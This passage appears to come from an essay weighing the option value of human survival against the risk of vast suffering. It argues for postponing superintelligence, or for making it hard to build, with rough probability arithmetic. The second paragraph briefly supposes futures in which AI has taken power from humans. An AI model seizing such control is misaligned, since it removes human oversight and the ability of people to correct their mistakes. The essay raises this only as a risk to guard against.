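Keeping a choice open has value only if somebody later makes it well. The Center on Long-Term Risk's guide discusses a similar argument by MacAskill about extinction. If humanity survives, people can reflect on their values and may discover moral priorities that we now neglect. Someone unsure which moral view is right might therefore put survival first, even if reducing suffering looks more important today. In 2018, Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz used option value as part of a case for reducing extinction risk, and DiGiovanni criticized that case in 2021.

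The guide's counterargument is that vast suffering is most likely in futures where people with typical human values have already lost control. If AI has taken power, reflective humans can't use the option. They may also lose it by settling distant stars before they have finished reflecting, because the colonies would be too far apart to coordinate. Survival therefore preserves the option mainly in the futures where vast suffering is least likely.

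This objection is weaker against the case for postponing superintelligence. A delay leaves humans in charge and postpones the technologies that could take the decision away from them. It may even help values improve. MacAskill mentions Max Planck's view that science advances mainly when older generations die and younger ones replace them, and suggests moral progress may work the same way. If so, rulers who lived for a thousand years could be worse at correcting moral mistakes than a series of ordinary generations.

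But the people in charge may be indifferent in the cases where building is most dangerous. Suppose 20% of possible future governments would ignore a warning about vast suffering. If indifference were unrelated to the danger, waiting would be worth 76 − 10 = 66 with a suffering weight of 1. But if cruel or careless governments are a major cause of the danger, perhaps 80% of the governments that receive a warning would ignore it. Waiting would then be worth only 76 − 40 = 36, less than building now. With a weight of 2, it would be worth −4, so never building would be best.

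Leaving the choice open also gives people many chances to get it wrong. If each generation has a 1% chance of building superintelligence recklessly, the chance that at least one of the next hundred does so is about 63%. This is the best reason to forgo superintelligence permanently instead of waiting a long time. But the present generation could bind all later ones only by creating institutions that nobody could overturn, and these might lock in other mistakes.

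A less drastic approach is to make building superintelligence difficult but not impossible, for example by requiring several successive governments to agree before anyone may begin. If this reduced the risk of a reckless launch from 1% to 0.1% per generation, the risk over a hundred generations would fall from 63% to about 10%. People could still build superintelligence if they ever had very good evidence that it was safe.
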